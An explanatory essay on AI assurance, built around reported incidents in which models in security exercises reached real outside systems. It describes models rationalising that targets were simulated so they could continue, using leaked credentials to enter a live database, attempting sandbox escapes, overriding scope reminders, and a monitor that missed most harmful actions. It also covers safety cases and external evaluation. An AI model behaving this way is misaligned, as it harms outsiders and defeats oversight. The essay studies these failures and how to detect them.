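Fifteen outside computers installed the Mythos 5 package. One of them, at a security company that scans new packages, leaked login details that the model used to enter the company's live database. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026.

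### What an alignment assessment can show

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of *alignment*, the match between a model's behaviour and what its developers intend. This was because the models had mostly written that they were in a simulation. In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, in which it regretted making "such strong claims about what Claude believed" on the basis of the model's own statements. It now found two kinds of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm.

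The researchers had used several methods, which gave these results for Mythos 5.

| Method | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the model's written reasoning | It clearly recognised signs of the real internet in 1% of its actions, but separate copies shown the same evidence piece by piece judged 79% of it to be real | Models do not write down everything that influences them |
| Interrupting the run with questions | It admitted possible real harm 13% of the time, and 27% when told its answer was private | The answers depend on the wording |
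| Editing the record and rerunning the model from there | Signs of the real internet changed what it wrote much more than what it did | The reruns start partway through the misbehaviour |
| Examining its internal activity | In 19% of the actions where it called the environment simulated, a tool found signs that it represented the environment as real | The tool can make things up |

The reruns seem the most informative, because they do not depend on the model's account of itself. Just before Mythos 5 committed to the attack, the researchers added realistic details, such as genuine security certificates. The model then wrote that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of reruns, up from about 11 per cent, but it still took actions outside the exercise in about 45 per cent. Only an explicit statement that the computer was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by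 its original route. Even then, in 22 per cent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

A reminder of which computers were in scope stopped the model 90 per cent of the time when given immediately before the next action, but only 40 per cent when given three turns earlier. A developer who tested instructions only in short conversations would miss this drop.

Reruns also changed the researchers' view of the internal model. In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that this model, its most recent, had stopped when it recognised a real company. When the researchers restarted it at the same point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of reruns. If it had an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have about a two-in-three chance of stopping within 200. But if the same cause kept it going each time, it might never stop. The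 researchers do not know which is closer to the truth.

Internal evidence would ideally show what the model had represented as true, regardless of what it wrote. Sifakis wants assessors to be able to inspect roughly this kind of knowledge. The main tool here translates a model's internal activity into a paragraph of plain language, and the researchers consider its results inconclusive. One of its descriptions, "building a justification for continuing", might reveal a hidden motive or might just summarise what the model was writing at the time.

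### Recreating the incidents in simulation

Most alignment tests put a model in an invented situation and watch what it does. Anthropic, as quoted by VentureBeat, says such tests concern difficult or high-stakes situations "rather than ordinary use cases". After the incidents, its researchers built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted computers. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and 33 per cent for the newer Mythos 5.1.

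In every harmful run, the model had correctly written that the situation was fake in some way. The results fit two explanations. The newer models may be harmless when they face real people, in which case 33 per cent greatly exaggerates the danger, as it did for model B. Or they may call a situation fake whenever that makes it easier to continue, as Mythos 5 apparently did on the real internet.

The absolute figures are also uncertain because another AI system ran the exercise and tried to provoke misbehaviour. The comparison between models is stronger evidence because they all faced the same kind of provocation. In a different set of simulated tasks, Mythos 5 tried to escape its restricted environment in 59 per cent of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none.

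Researchers could separate the two explanations more safely by testing models on real but worthless systems that the researchers own. They could register a small company, put a live website on the public internet, and truthfully tell the model that it has reached an outsider's site. A model that attacked only simulated targets should leave this one alone. The model would need a connection that could reach nothing else, and this precaution failed in the original exercises.

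Biased reasoning can also affect the systems that check a model. Anthropic used an AI monitor to review records of its models' completed work. When it reviewed the Mythos 5 record, it flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. Without that reasoning, it flagged about half. Two learned systems can share a mistake for reasons unrelated to their training, because one reads the other's output.

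### What kind of failure it was

Six of the first 141,006 runs that Anthropic searched led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. That rate, which looks respectable as a measure of reliability, mostly reflects how rarely the circumstances arose. When Anthropic recreated them, Mythos 5 did severe harm in most runs. The models also kept working for between 10 and 34 hours in each run, so someone who wanted a hacking tool might call them very reliable.

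The incidents were more clearly a failure of safety. Bloomfield and Rushby define safety as concerning the harm a system may do to its environment, and security as concerning the harm the environment may do to the system. By this distinction, Anthropic's exercises failed on safety and the companies they reached failed on security. The harm was small compared with an airliner crash, but the people whose records Opus 4.7 downloaded gained nothing from the exercise. This makes the failure hard to call minor if harm is weighed against benefit, as Avižienis and colleagues do.

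Avižienis and colleagues would also look for the fault, and there are several candidates. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos had called the Hugging Face break-in more a story about containment than about an attacker, and McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real* draws the same lessons from Anthropic's disclosure. Anthropic agrees that a properly isolated environment would have prevented its incidents. Poor isolation cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave it access to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes that test.

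Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe, which is important if trustworthiness means justified confidence. The checks had never included an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Anthropic and Irregular also had no good grounds for confidence in the isolation, because neither had adequately checked it. Confidence in the isolation would have been unjustified even if the models had behaved perfectly.

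The longer lists of qualities include some that concern people outside the exercise. The real company's users had no more say in the specification than the benefits claimant did, and the exercise violated their privacy. Accountability was better, because Anthropic notified the affected organisations and published the Mythos 5 record. However, the two organisations it had reached by 30 July did not know about the break-ins until Anthropic told them.

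Mark Ryan would deny that the models betrayed anybody and hold the companies responsible. Anthropic's response is compatible with this, since it said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. Sifakis's cognitive properties are more useful for deciding what those fixes should be. Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company and usually claimed to have permission. Stronger evidence that the company was real made almost no difference to its actions, but a notice forbidding access reduced its activity against the target from 69 per cent of reruns to 23 per cent, most of it just reading. A direct instruction from the operator stopped the activity.

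Clearer instructions would therefore probably help with Opus 4.7. They would do little for Mythos 5, which could override a reminder within three turns. The two models behaved in much the same way but need different fixes, like the two cars at the red light in Sifakis's example.

### Safety cases for frontier models

An assurance case for a frontier model, one of the most capable available, needs a main claim that makes sense for every use of the model. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes several arguments a developer might make. One is that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe. This argument stops working as models become more capable, and the developer may then have to argue that the model is able to cause a catastrophe but would not. Clymer and colleagues call this an argument from trustworthiness.

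Testers can often support the first argument by giving a model a dangerous task and every encouragement to complete it. If the model tries hard and fails, the result is evidence even if the model knows it is being tested, though the testers must still make sure that it is not failing on purpose. The second argument is about what the model would choose to do in untested situations, and evaluation awareness directly weakens the evidence for it.

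Anthropic has published arguments of this general kind. In its 2025 report on sabotage, it argued that the risk of its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", and that the same would hold for certain future models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, examined drafts of the argument and some non-public material for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

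Outside reviewers can find a doubtful step in a developer's argument even when they agree with its conclusion. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 considered the danger from AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. The same doubtful step might matter a great deal for the next model.

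To make this kind of checking routine, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state their safety claims and that outside evaluators try to verify or falsify them. Suppose a developer claims that its model will not attack outsiders when it cannot finish a task, and cites 10,000 tests without an attack. An evaluator could ask how many of the tests contained an impossible task. If none did, a model with Mythos 5's tendencies might pass them all, so by Bloomfield and Rushby's measure of evidence the tests would not support the claim.

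### Bloomfield and Rushby's objections

In 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby examined corporate and national frameworks for AI safety and found that nearly all of them ignored the architecture of the surrounding system. They considered *red teaming*, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour, a weak form of assurance. The usual remedy was to train the model further, which in their view "resembles the fox guarding the henhouse", because safety still depends on the component that nobody understands. They wanted strongly assured guards and several layers of defence.

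Bloomfield and Rushby also thought the frameworks concentrated on too few hazards, and complained that nobody explained how these were selected. The commitments AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024 dealt mainly with malicious use of extremely capable future systems. A merely adequate AI system could do great damage without any malice, for example by replacing workers and doing their jobs slightly worse.

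In later statements, Anthropic accepts much of the objection about architecture. It now describes a layered approach in which it expects each layer to fail sometimes, and it has added monitors that halt a test when a model probes its boundaries or unexpectedly reaches the internet. It also says that building alignment tests that represent a model's behaviour in use is an open research problem.

The company still defends further training. Its researchers took a partly trained version of Mythos 5 and trained it further on more tasks that reward a model for respecting limits, such as impossible tasks where the right response is to stop. Its average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). The released Mythos 5, which was trained on fewer such tasks, scored about 4.1. This is good evidence that training can reduce the problem, but the scores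 came from the company's own simulated tests, and experience with Mythos 5 had already shown how much such tests can miss.

### Proofs relative to a world model

Bloomfield and Rushby make a partial exception for *guaranteed safe AI*, an approach that Dalrymple and colleagues set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It combines a mathematical model of the world, a formal specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that provides a proof or a quantitative bound. ARIA, a British government research agency, funds a related programme, Safeguarded AI.

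Suppose an AI system runs a reservoir behind a dam 50 metres high. In the world model, rain and rivers raise the water by at most 3 metres a day, and open gates lower it by 3. The specification requires that the water never rise above 50 metres. A verifier could accept any plan that opens the gates whenever the water is above 47 metres. If the day starts at or below 47, the level cannot pass 50 by the next morning, and if it starts higher, the open gates stop it from rising. This proof covers every such plan, however the AI system produced it.

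The world model would not cover a storm that raises the water by 4 metres in a day, or a jammed gate. An assessor who sees a 1 per cent chance that the world model is wrong cannot rule out a risk of about 1 per cent, even if the proof limits the risk within the model to one in a million. The same reasoning applies to the expert's claim about a shutdown system.

The internet is harder to model than a river. An agent on it may affect package registries, automatic scanners and people it has never met, and nobody has a model that reliably predicts what they will all do. For the capture-the-flag exercises, an engineer could have written a world model with no connection to the internet and proved that nothing the agent did in the exercise could harm an outsider. The proof would have been correct, but it would not have prevented the break-ins.

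AI has made it much easier to verify software since 2024. But the proofs about Signal's code and other software libraries concern programs running on processors, which engineers can describe almost exactly. Making proofs easier helps much less with building an accurate model of a hospital or a financial market.

Bloomfield and Rushby think guaranteed safe AI deals explicitly with only three of their eight steps, namely the environment, the safety requirements and verification. Hazard analysis, validation of the requirements and the overall assurance case are missing or at best implicit, and they regard these as the most important and failure-prone steps. A team could add them, but it would then face the same difficulty as any other developer of critical software, though with a much better verifier.

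### Trusting the developer instead

Most people who rely on an AI model cannot inspect it, so they have to judge the company that made it. What they learn about the company is indirect evidence about the model, like a manufacturer's record of careful work, and it is stronger if outsiders can check the company's claims about itself.

Outside evaluators used to test mainly the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a company may already have used the model internally for months, and too narrow, because much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested (evaluation awareness), so it helps if evaluators can read training records and do not have to rely entirely on its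 behavior in tests.

METR had tried a broader approach earlier in the year for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some information would help criminals or competitors, so it wants evaluators to see that information and publish their reasoned conclusions.

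Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

That exception mattered three weeks later in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and it listed which kinds of evidence it could and could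 not discuss.

Readers of the assessment therefore know what METR concluded and roughly what is missing, but they cannot repeat the reasoning. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Jackson wanted a case that an independent outsider could check. A second evaluator with the same access could provide such a check without publishing secrets. If the two evaluators disagreed, readers would learn how much the conclusion depended on judgement.

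OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November, the company named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the means of controlling them (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce has six weeks to examine how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Transluce's review could be especially valuable, since an insider can ask whether a badly behaved model would have failed each test.

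The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles include time to fix problems before publication. A delay is sensible for a vulnerability that criminals could exploit, but less reassuring if people are already using the model and the finding would have changed their minds about using it. Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least learn what it could not examine.

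OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI's pilot program appears much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and OpenAI's voluntary decision to invite them, but thinks the pilot does not meet Altman's commitment. A company's record of keeping such promises is evidence about whether to trust it.

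Access does not guarantee that an evaluator will spot a problem. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early tasks meant to teach it to respect limits. The version without them did slightly worse in alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now regards removing the tasks as a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. An embedded evaluator could have seen both sets of results at the time, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, so the evaluator might well have approved the same version.
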